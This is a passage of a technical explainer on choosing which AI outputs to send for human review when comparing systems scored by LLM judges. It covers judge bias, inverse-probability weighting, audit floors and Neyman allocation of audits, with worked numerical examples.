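# Choosing which AI outputs to send for costly human review when comparing systems

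## The evaluation problem: cheap automated scores and expensive human labels

People who build AI systems often have to choose between several versions, such as two language models or one model under five different prompts. If a task has an answer key, a program can count the correct answers. Most open-ended tasks, such as writing a legal memo or replying to an angry customer, have no answer key, so qualified people have to read and rate the outputs, which is slow and expensive. Evaluators therefore often give this work to another language model, called an LLM (large language model) judge. The judge receives the case, the output and some grading instructions, and returns a score that is cheap but can be wrong.

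A common compromise is to have the automated judge score every output and human reviewers score a selection of them. The evaluator must decide which outputs to send to the reviewers and how to combine the two kinds of score. Methods for making these decisions come mostly from survey statistics, where Jerzy Neyman was studying how to divide up a sample by 1934, and from research on bandit problems, in which someone must choose repeatedly among options while still learning how good they are.

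Suppose a company has four versions of a support assistant and 2,000 answers from each. Scoring an answer with an automated judge costs 1 unit, and a human review costs 20. Judging all 8,000 answers costs 8,000 units, and having people review them all would add 160,000. If people review only one answer in ten, the total is 24,000 units, a seventh of the cost of judging and reviewing every answer.

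*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same cost ratio, with $0.01 for a judge call and $0.20 for a review. The paper treats the problem at length and has three versions. The first, from January 2026, was titled *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits*. The March and November 2026 versions share the newer title but differ in their theorems and experiments.

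At $0.20 a review, the company could have all 8,000 answers checked for $1,600, and many companies would just pay. Expert time usually costs far more than that. For GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had experienced professionals compare pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them, and a single comparison took over an hour on average. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, collected 3,069 ratings and preferences from practising lawyers and valued the time at about $48,500, or roughly $16 a judgment. (Much of that work was unpaid, so the figure is an estimate of worth and not a bill.)

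Automated judges are much cheaper than human reviewers. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the language-model judges cost between $0.37 and $4.11 per thousand checks of one text against one criterion. Long outputs cost more to judge. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), judging one research report cost $0.27 on average. The human and judge prices come from different tasks, so their ratio is only a rough guide, but twenty to one looks low for specialist work.

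### The order of decisions

The basic setting is the same in the March and November versions of Ao and colleagues' paper. Evaluation proceeds in rounds of five steps each.

1. The evaluator picks one system, k, using whatever the earlier rounds have shown.
2. A case arrives at random from the pool of cases that matter, and the system produces an output for it.
3. The judge returns a score F between 0 and 1. This costs c_F.
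4. The evaluator looks at the score and at the context X, meaning everything else that is available before review: the input, its type, the output itself. On that basis the evaluator sets an audit probability π, writes it down, and draws lots.
5. If the draw comes up "audit", a reviewer returns the human label Y, on the same scale, at a cost of c_Y. Otherwise Y stays unknown.

The evaluator sees the judge score before deciding whether to send an output for human review, so the score can guide that decision. A refund request with a middling score can get a high audit probability, and a routine password reset a low one. The probability may also depend on the system and on all earlier results, but not on the human label Y, which nobody has seen yet. The evaluator selects outputs at random, using these probabilities, because a plain average of hand-picked labels can be wrong however many there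 are. Recording the probabilities makes it possible to correct for the uneven selection.

The evaluator wants to compare each system's mean human label over the whole pool of cases, written θ_k. Using the human label as the standard is a convenience, since reviewers make mistakes too. The best system has the largest θ_k, and the gap Δ is the difference between its mean and another system's. In the bandit literature, the systems are "arms", named after the levers of slot machines.

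The bill after any number of rounds is

total cost = c_F × (number of evaluations) + c_Y × (number of audits).

If the audit rate, the average of π over all outputs, is ρ, then one evaluation costs c_F + ρ·c_Y on average. If the judge costs 1 unit per output and human review costs 20, an audit rate of 10% brings the average to 3 units, 2 of them for human review. The judge and human review cost the same at an audit rate of 5%. Below that rate, the judge costs more, and cutting audits further saves little.

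Running the system also costs money. When an agent takes an hour of computing to produce an output, c_F has to include the cost of that hour as well as the judge call. Sometimes one piece of human work serves several systems. If a reviewer establishes the correct category of a support ticket, that answer can be used to score the output of every system that handled the ticket. In the November version of their paper, Ao and colleagues call this a shared reference and count its cost once.

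### Why the judge alone cannot settle the comparison

The mean human label of a system splits into two parts:

θ_k = (mean judge score of k) + (mean of Y − F for k).

The difference Y − F is the residual, the amount by which the judge was off on one output. Judge scores alone are enough to estimate the first part. The second part needs human labels. Call the judge's average error on system k its bias, b_k, counted as positive when the judge is too generous. For two systems, then,

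difference in judge means = (θ_1 − θ_2) + (b_1 − b_2).

A judge that scores every system 0.1 too high does not bias the comparison, because the error cancels when one system's average score is subtracted from the other's. The errors can vary from case to case, as long as they average out to the same amount for both systems. The comparison is biased when those averages differ. Suppose the judge scores long answers too high and version 3 of the assistant writes longer answers than the other system. Version 3 will come out ahead, even if it is worse, whenever this advantage is larger than its true deficit. More judge scores reduce the random error but do not change the difference in bias, b_1 − b_2, so an estimate from 100,000 outputs will be precise but still off by that difference.

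Could a cleverer rule get around this, one that looks at the whole pattern of judge scores and not only at the averages? Ao and colleagues prove in the November version that none can, with an example small enough to check by hand. There are two systems, and the judge's score is always 0 or 1. In the first of two possible worlds, the human label follows from the judge score like this:

| First world | Label when the judge gives 0 | Label when the judge gives 1 | True mean |
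|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| System 2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

For both systems, the judge's two possible scores are equally likely, so the true means are 0.6 for system 1 and 0.4 for system 2. In the second world the two rows are swapped, so system 2 has the mean of 0.6 and should win.

Any rule that uses only judge scores picks system 1 with the same probability, q, in both worlds, because both systems' scores are fair coin flips in each. This holds even if the rule uses earlier scores to decide which system to test next and when to stop. The rule is wrong with probability 1 − q in the first world and q in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds the rule is wrong at least half the time, which is no better than choosing at random.

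The judge in this example does very well by the usual standards. Its score predicts the human label perfectly within each system, and the correlation between score and label is 0.97 when the two systems are pooled. It would pass validation without comment. But it scores one system 0.1 too low and the other 0.1 too high, which is enough to leave the comparison between them uncertain. A single human label resolves that uncertainty. If a reviewer gives an output of system 1 a 0.2 or a 1.0, this is the first world.

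The theorem describes the worst case, in which the judge's bias can take any value. If an evaluator knew that the bias differed by at most 0.05 between two systems, and one system led by 0.2 in a large sample of judge scores, the evaluator could identify the better system without any audits. Some earlier work on bandits with cheap approximate measurements assumes that the bias is known or bounded. But establishing such a bound would usually require comparing judge scores with human labels on the same systems.

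### How far judge error differs in practice

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) measured the differences on records from Chatbot Arena, where users see answers from two anonymous systems and vote for the better one. Five judge models from three providers re-judged 4,000 of these contests among nine systems. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The table gives the judge's average score for each provider's systems minus the voters' average, so a positive number means the judge scored them higher than the voters did.

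| Judge | Anthropic's systems | Google's | OpenAI's | Mistral's | Alibaba's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.101 | +0.081 | −0.019 | −0.159 | −0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.072 | +0.091 | +0.002 | −0.154 | −0.169 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.104 | +0.126 | +0.099 | −0.066 | −0.032 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.245 | −0.114 | −0.074 | −0.125 | −0.145 |
| Flash-Lite (Gemini 3.1) | −0.110 | +0.155 | +0.125 | −0.105 | −0.062 |

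A judge's maker does not predict these numbers. Haiku marks down systems from Anthropic, its own maker, and the judge that favours those systems most comes from OpenAI. Judges do tend to favour their own responses, though. Arena, the company behind the voting site, reported in September 2026 that they prefer them 70% more often than humans do.

As a result, some judges ranked the systems very differently from the voters. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 between the judges' rankings and the voters'. More verdicts helped only the judges that were already good. On 23 pairs of systems where the voters had a clear preference, Haiku and Flash-Lite each reliably identified the preferred system in 22, with only 25 verdicts per pair. Opus failed on 8 pairs and Luna on 16, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair.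 Without the human votes, an evaluator would not have known which judges to trust. Checking one judge against another would not replace those votes, since Haiku and Flash-Lite got the same pair wrong.

The size of these effects is uncertain because the reference is one vote by one user, which records a preference rather than whether the answer was correct, and because Luna ran with its reasoning switched off. A more careful set-up might well reduce Luna's +0.245. Disabled reasoning does not explain the results for Opus and Sonnet, which ran with some reasoning and still ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth of nine, whereas the voters ranked it seventh.

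*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) found a similar pattern across prompts instead of systems. Six models answered questions about nonexistent cities, films and scientists under six prompt conditions, some neutral and some that pressed the model for an answer. An automatic pipeline flagged answers that made unsupported claims, and Crayton then audited 288 answers, 48 for each condition. The pipeline scored well overall, with an F1 of 0.916 (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases that are flagged, and its maximum is 1). However, its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% (1 in 38) under one condition to 33.3% (7 in 21) under another.

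Those are small counts, and the difference in rates was not statistically significant (p = 0.105). The raters in the audit were also language models, so the figures measure disagreement between models and involve no human labels. A second audit in the same paper is stronger evidence because it compared the prompts on the same 300 combinations of model and question. By the pipeline's scores, a prompt professing certainty raised unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points over a neutral one. By the audit labels, the rise was 2.3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. The pipeline was badly off for this comparison but accurate for another on the same questions, where the audit labels changed the estimate only from −16.3 to −16.7 points.

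Crayton also spells out where such bias comes from when labels are simply yes or no. Let p be the true share of "yes" for a system, α the judge's rate of false "yes" verdicts and β its rate of false "no" verdicts. The bias is then

b = α(1 − p) − βp.

Because p appears in the formula, a judge with the same error rates on two systems can still be biased by different amounts. If both error rates are 10% and the systems truly succeed on 80% and 40% of cases, the judge's scores will be 74% and 42%, which shrinks the gap from 40 points to 32. This kind of distortion doesn't change the order of the systems as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1, so the judge can rank the wrong system higher only if its error rates differ between systems.

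An evaluator therefore learns rather little from an overall agreement figure, which is often what validation reports provide. Patwardhan and colleagues do not treat the automated grader for GDPval as a full substitute for expert graders, even though it agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% between the experts themselves. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, three model graders each agreed with an engineer on 85 to 86% of individual grading criteria. When choosing the better of two attempts, they agreed with the engineer on 14, 13 and 9 of 15 pairs. The graders were thus nearly identical on single criteria but differed on comparisons, although 15 pairs is a very small sample.

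Judge scores can be good enough for some comparisons, but the evaluator cannot tell from the scores which comparisons those are. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), three different models took first place on the benchmark MT-Bench depending on which of five judges scored them. On a second benchmark, MindEval, four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order.

### Three different aims

Where labels should go also depends on what they are for. One evaluator may want to estimate a single system's mean, for instance to tell a regulator that the assistant resolves 82% of complaints, give or take two points. Labels should then go wherever the judge's errors on that system are hardest to predict. Another evaluator may want to find the best of several systems, which the bandit literature calls best-arm identification. If the four assistants have true means of 0.81, 0.79, 0.65 and 0.50, most of the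 effort should go into separating the first two, and rough estimates of the others are enough. The evaluator can either fix a budget and minimize the probability of a wrong choice, or fix an acceptable error probability δ and minimize spending. Ao and colleagues set out to solve the second version in both their March paper and their later one. A third aim arises when the systems are already serving customers. The evaluator then tries to limit regret, the total loss from giving customers worse help than the best system would have given. That means moving traffic away from weak systems early, sometimes before the evidence against them is solid. An evaluator working from stored outputs doesn't have this concern, since running the worst assistant again on an old ticket requires a judge call and perhaps a review, but no customer sees the answer.

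## Why the audit probability must be known and positive

The audit probability π is the chance that the draw for an output comes up "audit". For round t, it is

π_t = P(A_t = 1 | all earlier records, the system k_t, the context X_t, the judge score F_t),

where A_t is 1 if the output goes to a reviewer and 0 if it does not. The conditions to the right of the bar leave out the human label Y_t, and the draw must not depend on it indirectly either. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, ensure this with a random number. The computer draws it uniformly between 0 and 1 and requests an audit if it is no larger than π_t. Since the number has no connection with the output, good and bad outputs that look alike on record have the same chance of review.

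The audit probability π differs from both the judge's confidence and the audit rate ρ. An evaluator can use the judge's confidence to set π, but an output with 90% judge confidence may have an audit probability of 0.02 or 0.5, depending on what the evaluator chose. The audit rate is the average of π over all outputs, so a sensible rate doesn't guarantee that every output has a chance of being reviewed. For example, a fixed threshold, such as "review every output with judge confidence below 80%", sets π to 1 for some outputs and 0 for all the others, which can leave a large group that no reviewer will see.

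### How a plain average picks the wrong system

Suppose system A has produced 1,000 outputs that a reviewer would mark as pass or fail. The judge is unsure about half of them, and the evaluator audits those at a higher rate. The last two columns give expected numbers.

| System A's outputs | Number | True pass rate | π | Labels | Passes among the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge unsure | 500 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 200 | 80 |
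| Judge sure | 500 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50 | 45 |

System A's true pass rate is 0.65, but the plain mean of its 250 labels is 125/250, or 0.50, because four fifths of the labels come from the half of its outputs where it does worse. System B's true pass rate is 0.62, and its plain mean is about right because the evaluator audits each of its outputs with probability 0.25. B therefore appears better by about 12 points when the plain means are compared, although A is better by 3.

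Adding more outputs does not remove the bias. Ao and colleagues prove in the November version of their paper that the plain mean converges to E[πY]/E[π] instead of E[Y]. For system A, this limit is 0.125/0.25, which is again 0.50.

We can correct this by counting each label as 1/π outputs. A label from the unsure half then counts as 2.5 outputs and a label from the sure half as 10. The estimated number of passes is 80 × 2.5 + 45 × 10 = 650 in 1,000, which is correct. Horvitz and Thompson published this weighting in 1952. In *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, de Waal and Scholtus (2023) explain that it was important because it showed that a sample with unequal chances of selection can give unbiased estimates, provided that the chances are known and none of them is zero.

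Weights are needed even when all systems share one audit rule. In an example from the November version, Ao and colleagues apply the same rule to two systems whose judge scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The rule audits every output that scores above 0.5 and a small fraction of the rest. On system 1 the judge is always right, so the true mean is 0.5. On system 2 the correct score is 1 for every low-scoring output and 1 minus the judge's score for every high-scoring one, so the true mean is 0.625. If the small fraction is 10%, the unweighted means of the audited outputs approach 0.70 for system 1 and 0.32 for system 2. The ranking is reversed because the rule mostly selects system 1's best outputs and system 2's worst.

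### The corrected score

Weighting the labels ignores the judge scores of the 750 outputs that nobody reviewed. The corrected score uses them as well:

corrected score = F + (A/π)(Y − F).

An output without an audit keeps its judge score. An audited output gets its judge score plus the residual divided by the audit probability π. For example, if an output has a judge score of 0.8, a human label of 0.5 and an audit probability of 0.1, its residual is −0.3. Its corrected score is 0.8 nine times in ten, and 0.8 − 0.3/0.1 = −2.2 one time in ten. The average over the two possibilities is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−2.2) = 0.5, which is the human label, even though −2.2 makes no sense as a rating.

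The general proof takes the same steps. Hold fixed the label Y and everything the evaluator knew before the draw. Only A is still random, and it equals 1 with probability π, so A/π has an average of π/π = 1. Therefore

E[corrected score | Y and all pre-draw information] = F + 1 × (Y − F) = Y.

Averaging over the cases turns Y into θ_k. The average corrected score of a fixed number of outputs is thus an unbiased estimate of the system's mean human label. (Someone who stops as soon as the results look clear does not have a fixed number and needs extra protection, which comes later.)

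The proof assumes that the draw does not use the unseen label, that the recorded π is the probability actually used, and that π is never zero, since the formula divides by it. It assumes nothing about the judge, which may be biased by any amount and in different directions on different systems.

If π is the same for every output, the corrected score gives the same estimate as prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and others introduced in 2023 to combine many machine predictions with a few true labels. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) identify it in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* with the difference estimator, as survey statisticians had long called it. Zrnic and Candès (2024) let π vary from item to item in *Active Statistical Inference*, which evaluators need for targeted audits.

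How precise is the corrected score? With the label and the pre-draw information still fixed, its variance is (Y − F)²(1 − π)/π. Adding the variation of the labels themselves gives the variance for one output, here in the arrangement that Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, use:

Var(Y) − E[(Y − F)²] + E[(Y − F)²/π].

The variance of an average over n independent outputs is this expression divided by n. The first term would remain even if people reviewed every output, because the outputs are only a sample of the cases that matter. The other two terms together are the variance added by leaving outputs unreviewed, and they cancel when π is 1 throughout. The choice of audit rule affects only the last term, which grows quickly when the judge's error is large and the audit probability is small.

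Suppose the judge scores each of system A's unsure outputs 0.5 and each sure one 0.9. The expected squared errors are then 0.25 and 0.09, and the three terms come to 0.2275 − 0.17 + 0.7625 = 0.82. With 1,000 outputs, the standard error is about 0.029. Weighting the same labels without the judge scores (setting F to 0) would give a standard error of 0.068, and reviewing all 1,000 outputs would give 0.015.

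The correction removes the bias, but 250 labels are still too few to be confident that A beats B, because A's lead of 0.03 is only about one standard error. The audit rule in this example could also be better. The judge errs less on the sure half, but that half still contributes 0.45 of the 0.7625 in the last term because its errors are divided by 0.1 instead of 0.4. Auditing each output with probability 0.25 would have used the same number of labels on average and given a slightly smaller standard error of 0.027. The next section covers the best shape for π.

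### Putting a better prediction in place of the judge score

Nothing in the proof depends on F coming from the judge. Any prediction m of the human label can take its place:

m + (A/π)(Y − m).

Statisticians call the average of these scores the augmented inverse-propensity estimator, with "propensity" meaning the probability of observing a label. Bang and Robins (2005) trace estimators of this type to the 1990s, including *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed* (1994). In that paper, Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao studied regression when some variables were missing for some people, by design or by accident. They too required the probability of a complete record to stay away from zero.

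An evaluator can fit m to the labels already collected. In the November version, Ao and colleagues suggest m = a + λF, cut off at 0 and 1, with a and λ estimated from earlier audits. If the judge has been scoring a system 0.3 too high, a fitted m can subtract that amount from later scores. Without this correction, a constant bias of b adds b² to the expected squared error. Here that is 0.09, which the last term of the variance multiplies by ten wherever π is 0.1. When the judge's scores are close to useless, the fit can shrink λ towards zero without biasing the average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that, with uniform sampling, the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased.

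No labels are available for fitting at the start, so Gao and colleagues first audit all outputs at the same rate, with m set to 1/2. In their experiments, they start fitting once they have 30 labels.

The evaluator must fix m before the current draw. If the prediction instead memorizes labels, m equals Y for an audited output and F for an unaudited one. The correction Y − m is then zero for every audited output, and the expected score is πY + (1 − π)F. For the output with a judge score of 0.8, a label of 0.5 and π = 0.1, the expected score is 0.77. Nine tenths of the judge's error remains, and an evaluator who checked the residuals would not detect it.

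Real models memorize only partly, but the damage can still be large. Song and colleagues trained a model to predict house prices using data from 46,418 locations where the prices were known, then used its predictions to estimate how prices relate to income, night-time lighting and road length. In one set of 200 runs, they trained the model on 2,000 labels, including the 1,000 they used for the estimates. The 90% intervals for the income coefficient were about a third as wide as those from the labels alone, and only 51% of them contained the true value. When the model had never seen the labels used for estimation, coverage was between 89% and 94%. When the training set included 23,000 other labels, the reuse did no visible harm, presumably because the 1,000 labels then had little influence on the model. These results are for regression coefficients, but the same mechanism applies to means.

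An evaluator who works through the outputs in sequence avoids the problem by fitting m to past labels only. If all the draws happen at once, the evaluator can instead divide the outputs into groups and predict each group's labels with a model fitted to the labels of the other groups. According to *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026), this leaves the estimate exactly unbiased if every item gets its own independent draw and all items, reviewed or not, are grouped without regard to which ones the draw selects. Leaving out an item's own label is not enough, because the prediction may still depend on whether the item was audited.

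### What breaks the correction

If the evaluator audits only the outputs of system A that the judge is unsure of, the other half of the outputs have an audit probability of zero. The evaluator can learn that the audited half pass at a rate of 0.4, but no number of these labels will narrow the pass rate of the other half, which could be anything from 0 to 1. System A's mean could therefore be anything from 0.2 to 0.7. System B's mean of 0.62 lies inside that range, so no calculation can rank the two. Using the judge's estimate of 0.9 for the unaudited half gives the right answer in this example, but only because the judge happens to be right about those outputs, and the evaluator has no label to confirm it. A group of outputs can safely go unaudited if the comparison there is already settled, for instance because both systems gave the same answer and any label would score them alike.

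A tiny positive probability satisfies the proof, but in practice it is hardly better than zero. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs have π = 0.001, and the judge scores all of them 0.5 too high. In about nine evaluations out of ten, nobody reviews any of the 100, and the judge's error stays in the estimate. In the tenth, a single label lowers the average by 0.5. The estimate is unbiased only over many repetitions, and an evaluator runs it once. The usual error bars don't reveal the problem, because they are calculated from the residuals that reviewers happened to see.

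Koomullil estimated how much private grant money US universities receive for research, using machine readings of 121,070 short grant descriptions and human readings of 651. When each text's probability of review was based on its predicted error, with no lower limit, the intervals contained the true total less often than they should have. Setting a minimum probability for every text improved the coverage and reduced, but did not eliminate, the loss from a badly calibrated predictor.

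This minimum is the audit floor, π_min. It applies to each output, so it must be below the audit rate ρ to leave room for targeting. Zrnic and Candès set a floor by mixing the targeted rule with a uniform one. For sequential work, they weight the two equally by default, so at an audit rate of 10% every output has at least a 5% chance of being audited. A corrected score can then range from −19 to 20, which will matter again for deciding when to stop.

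Suppose the log has π = 0.1 for every output in system A's sure half, but the reviewers skim the queue and favor cases where something seems to have gone wrong. They read 10 of the 50 failures and 40 of the 450 passes. This is 50 reviews out of 500, which matches the logged rate, so the total doesn't reveal the problem. The corrected estimate of this half's pass rate is now 0.8 instead of 0.9, which brings system A's estimated mean to 0.60 and again ranks system B first.

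Song and colleagues deliberately produced this kind of selection in the housing data by making expensive locations two, five or ten times as likely to get a label. All six methods they ran, including an analysis of the labels alone, gave biased estimates. The bias generally grew as the selection got stronger.

This happens even if reviewers never see the label, as long as they react to something that predicts it and is missing from the record. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) simulated heart patients whose chance of a diagnostic test depended on one recorded feature and one further factor. Weights estimated from the recorded feature alone didn't change a model's predictions, but weights based on the true probabilities raised its AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks patients, to 0.638, where 0.5 is chance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective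 Labels* (2026) analyzes the same problem mathematically. If the person selecting cases sees information that the record lacks, the paper derives only a range of possible answers. To get a single answer, it assumes that selection depends only on recorded information and that every kind of case has a positive chance of being selected.

Reviewers may also skip some of the cases they are sent, which makes the true probability of a label, q, lower than the logged probability, π. The expected corrected score is then F + (q/π)(Y − F), where F is the judge's score and Y is the reviewer's. If reviewers skip one in five sampled cases at random, q/π is 0.8 and a fifth of the judge's error remains. If they skip the hard cases, the remaining error depends on which cases they skip.

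Interesting cases are often worth reading because they show how a system fails. Reviewers can read as many as they like, as long as the average excludes the labels from these extra cases.

If the audit probabilities weren't logged, a single output can't reveal its own, because it was drawn only once and an "audit" result is compatible with a probability of 0.1 as well as 0.4. If the rule was simple and used only recorded information, the evaluator can sometimes work out the probabilities afterwards. For system A, 200 of the 500 unsure outputs and 50 of the 500 sure ones were labeled, which gives 0.4 and 0.1. But adaptive rules change with every batch of results, and if nobody kept the old versions, there may be no group of outputs that shared a probability.

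If the audit probabilities π were not recorded, the evaluator has to model them. Robins and colleagues allowed for this, and later work made it safer. Bang and Robins call an estimator doubly robust if it converges to the truth when either the selection model or the outcome model is correct. With a logged π, neither model has to be correct. Collecting more labels under the same unrecorded rule only brings the plain average closer to E[πY]/E[π]. The reliable repair is to draw a new sample from all the stored outputs, this time with known probabilities, and base the correction on those labels.

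## Where to spend a fixed number of audits

System A's audit rule correctly favored outputs on which the judge had low confidence, but it favored them too heavily and did slightly worse than uniform auditing. The right proportions are the solution to a small optimization problem, and that solution is simple.

### The square-root rule

The audit rule affects the variance of the corrected score only through the term E[(Y − F)²/π]. The evaluator has to set π before seeing the label, so what counts is the average squared residual among all outputs that look the same at that moment. This is the judge's expected squared error, g:

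g = E[(Y − F)² | system k, context X, judge score F].

The evaluator wants to minimize the audit term E[g/π] while keeping the average of π at ρ and every π between the audit floor and 1.

Raising π a little for one kind of output lowers the audit term by g/π² for each unit of audit probability added. If this number is larger for one kind of output than for another, the evaluator can shift some audits there, and the variance falls at no extra cost. Under the best rule no such shift is left to make, so g/π² must have the same value everywhere. Calling that value λ gives

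g/π² = λ, and therefore π = √(g/λ).

The audit probability is proportional to √g, the typical size of the judge's error. The evaluator chooses λ so that the probabilities average ρ, raises any probability below the floor to the floor, and lowers any above 1 to 1. The evaluator then has to adjust λ slightly to keep the average at ρ.

No other rule with the same average ρ does better. For each output, g/p + λp is a convex function of p, and the clipped rule picks its lowest point in the allowed range. Another rule with the same average therefore can't have a smaller E[g/π] + λρ, and since λρ is the same for both rules, it can't have a smaller E[g/π]. Ao and colleagues prove the result along these lines in the March version of their paper.

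Neyman showed in 1934 that a survey of a population divided into groups, or strata, should sample each stratum in proportion to its size times the standard deviation within it. Statisticians call this the Neyman rule. Zrnic and Candès applied it to labels that correct a model's predictions. In the November version of their paper, Ao and colleagues credit both works and make the rule optional.

For system A, g is 0.25 on the unsure half and 0.09 on the sure half, so √g is 0.5 and 0.3. The audit probabilities for the unsure and sure halves should therefore have a ratio of 5 to 3.

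| Audit rule for system A | π if unsure | π if sure | Audit term | Standard error, 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.0286 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.0272 |
| Neyman | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.0264 |

The best rule is only slightly better than the uniform one, and overshooting did more harm than the best rule does good.

An evaluator can easily target too strongly. If audit probabilities are proportional to g instead of its square root, g/π equals E[g]/ρ for every output. This is the same audit term as under uniform auditing, so targeting has no benefit. With two kinds of output, whatever their shares, targeting helps only if the ratio of their audit probabilities lies between 1 and the ratio of their values of g. For system A the upper limit is 0.25/0.09, or about 2.8, so the original rule's ratio of 4 was too high.

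Auditing in proportion to a classifier's uncertainty leads to the same problem. For labels with several classes, Zrnic and Candès suggest auditing in proportion to 1 − max p, where max p is the highest probability the classifier gives to any class. Suppose the label is yes/no, the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, and it predicts the likelier answer. The prediction is then wrong with probability 1 − max p. A wrong answer has a squared error of 1, so 1 − max p is also g, and auditing in proportion to it does no better than uniform auditing. This rule would audit predictions made with 60% confidence eight times as often as those made with 95% confidence, when the right factor is 2.8. Auditing in proportion to the square root of 1 − max p solves the problem. Mixing in some uniform auditing, as Zrnic and Candès do in sequential work, also brings the ratio back into the useful range.

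### How much targeting can save

Under uniform auditing the audit term is E[g]/ρ. Under the Neyman rule it is (E[√g])²/ρ, as long as no output hits the floor or the ceiling of 1. The difference is the gain from targeting:

gain = (E[g] − (E[√g])²)/ρ = Var(√g)/ρ.

Targeting audits produces a gain only when the judge's errors are larger on some outputs than on others. If the judge is equally wrong on all outputs, even badly wrong, a label is equally useful wherever it goes, and the way to improve the comparison is to collect more labels or write a better prompt. The gain as a share of the uniform audit term is Var(√g)/E[g], so a larger audit budget doesn't change the percentage.

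In the March version, Ao and colleagues test the rule in a simulation with two segments of equal size. The variance of the residual is 0.25 in the noisy segment and 0.05 in the quiet one, so the judge's squared error is five times as large in the noisy segment. The audit probabilities should therefore differ by a factor of √5, or 2.24. At an overall audit rate of 10%, that means auditing 13.8% of the noisy segment and 6.2% of the quiet one. The audit term falls by 13%, from 0.15/0.1 = 1.50 to about 1.31.

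In the simulation, the rule saved 21.2% of total cost when it used the true variances and 7.8% when it had to learn them from the audits. A rule that is still learning the variances should save less than 13%, because it spreads its early audits too evenly.

The formula can't explain the higher saving of 21%. Ao and colleagues kept the average audit rate the same for all policies, so an evaluation should cost the same under each, and the number of evaluations needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance. The saving should therefore be close to 13%. The parts of the variance that don't depend on π could raise it to 14% at most, and only if human labels never varied. To save 21%, the squared errors would have to differ by a factor of about ten instead of five.

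The stopping rule makes the result more puzzling. In the March version, the algorithm stops when the systems' confidence intervals separate. The width of those intervals depends on the number of evaluations and the audit floor, but not on where the audits went, so moving audits to the noisy segment makes the estimates steadier without narrowing the intervals. One possible explanation is that the policies ended up with slightly different audit rates. At the paper's prices, cutting the audit rate from 10% to 6.8% would make a run with the same number of evaluations 21.2% cheaper. Chance may also have contributed, since most of the synthetic tests average only 20 to 30 runs. The paper reports neither the realized audit rates nor a separate number of runs for this test, so neither explanation can be checked, and 13% is the safer figure to plan with.

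The next table applies the formula to other pairs of equal segments.

| Ratio of squared errors, g | Ratio of audit probabilities | Reduction in the audit term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 2.24 | 13% |
| 9 | 3 | 20% |
| 25 | 5 | 31% |
| 100 | 10 | 40% |

With two equal segments, the reduction can never reach 50%, because even a judge that is perfect on half of the outputs leaves the other half to audit. The reduction can be larger when errors are concentrated in a small share of the outputs. Ao and colleagues construct a case in which a few outputs account for nearly all of the error and the evaluator reviews every one of them. As the error in the other outputs shrinks, the audit term under uniform auditing approaches 1/ρ times the term under targeted auditing, or ten times when the audit rate ρ is 10%. The ratio cannot exceed 1/ρ, because no output can have an audit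 probability above 1, although Ao and colleagues describe uniform auditing as "arbitrarily less efficient".

The audit floor reduces the gain when errors are very uneven. At an audit rate of 10%, a floor of 0.05 has no effect in the table until the ratio of squared errors passes 9. At a ratio of 100, it lowers the reduction from 40% to 32%, a modest loss for protection against a group of outputs that the judge only seems to get right. In the two-segment example, giving equal weight to the Neyman rule and uniform auditing still reduces the audit term by 9%, about three quarters of the full gain. The audit probabilities therefore don't have to be very accurate, as long as they are higher where errors are larger and the differences between them aren't too exaggerated.

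Allocating audits well often helps more when the judge is weak. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audits labels that a language model gave to postings. Compared with a mostly proportional design, Neyman allocation cut the variance by 21 to 42% with a weak label and by 6 to 19% with a better one.

### Judge uncertainty, judge error and label variance

To use the rule, an evaluator needs a number for every output, and people often confuse three candidates.

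The judge's stated uncertainty is the easiest to get, because the judge can report it for every output without any human labels. The expected squared error g describes how far the judge's score tends to be from the human label. Estimating it takes human labels. So does estimating the label variance σ², which is the variance of the human label given everything known before review:

σ² = Var(Y | system k, context X, judge score F).

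It measures how much the labels still differ among outputs that look alike on record. If m is the average label of such outputs, then

g = σ² + (m − F)².

The judge's squared error is the sum of an unpredictable part, σ², and the square of a predictable bias. A fitted prediction can remove the bias, but σ² would remain even if the prediction used everything in the record.

The difference matters most when a judge is confident but wrong by a constant amount. Suppose half of a system's outputs answer refund requests and half answer technical questions. The judge gives every refund answer 0.9 with complete confidence, but reviewers give these answers 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The judge gives technical answers 0.5 with low confidence. Reviewers also give these answers 0.5 on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.3.

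| | Refunds | Technical questions |
|---|---|---|
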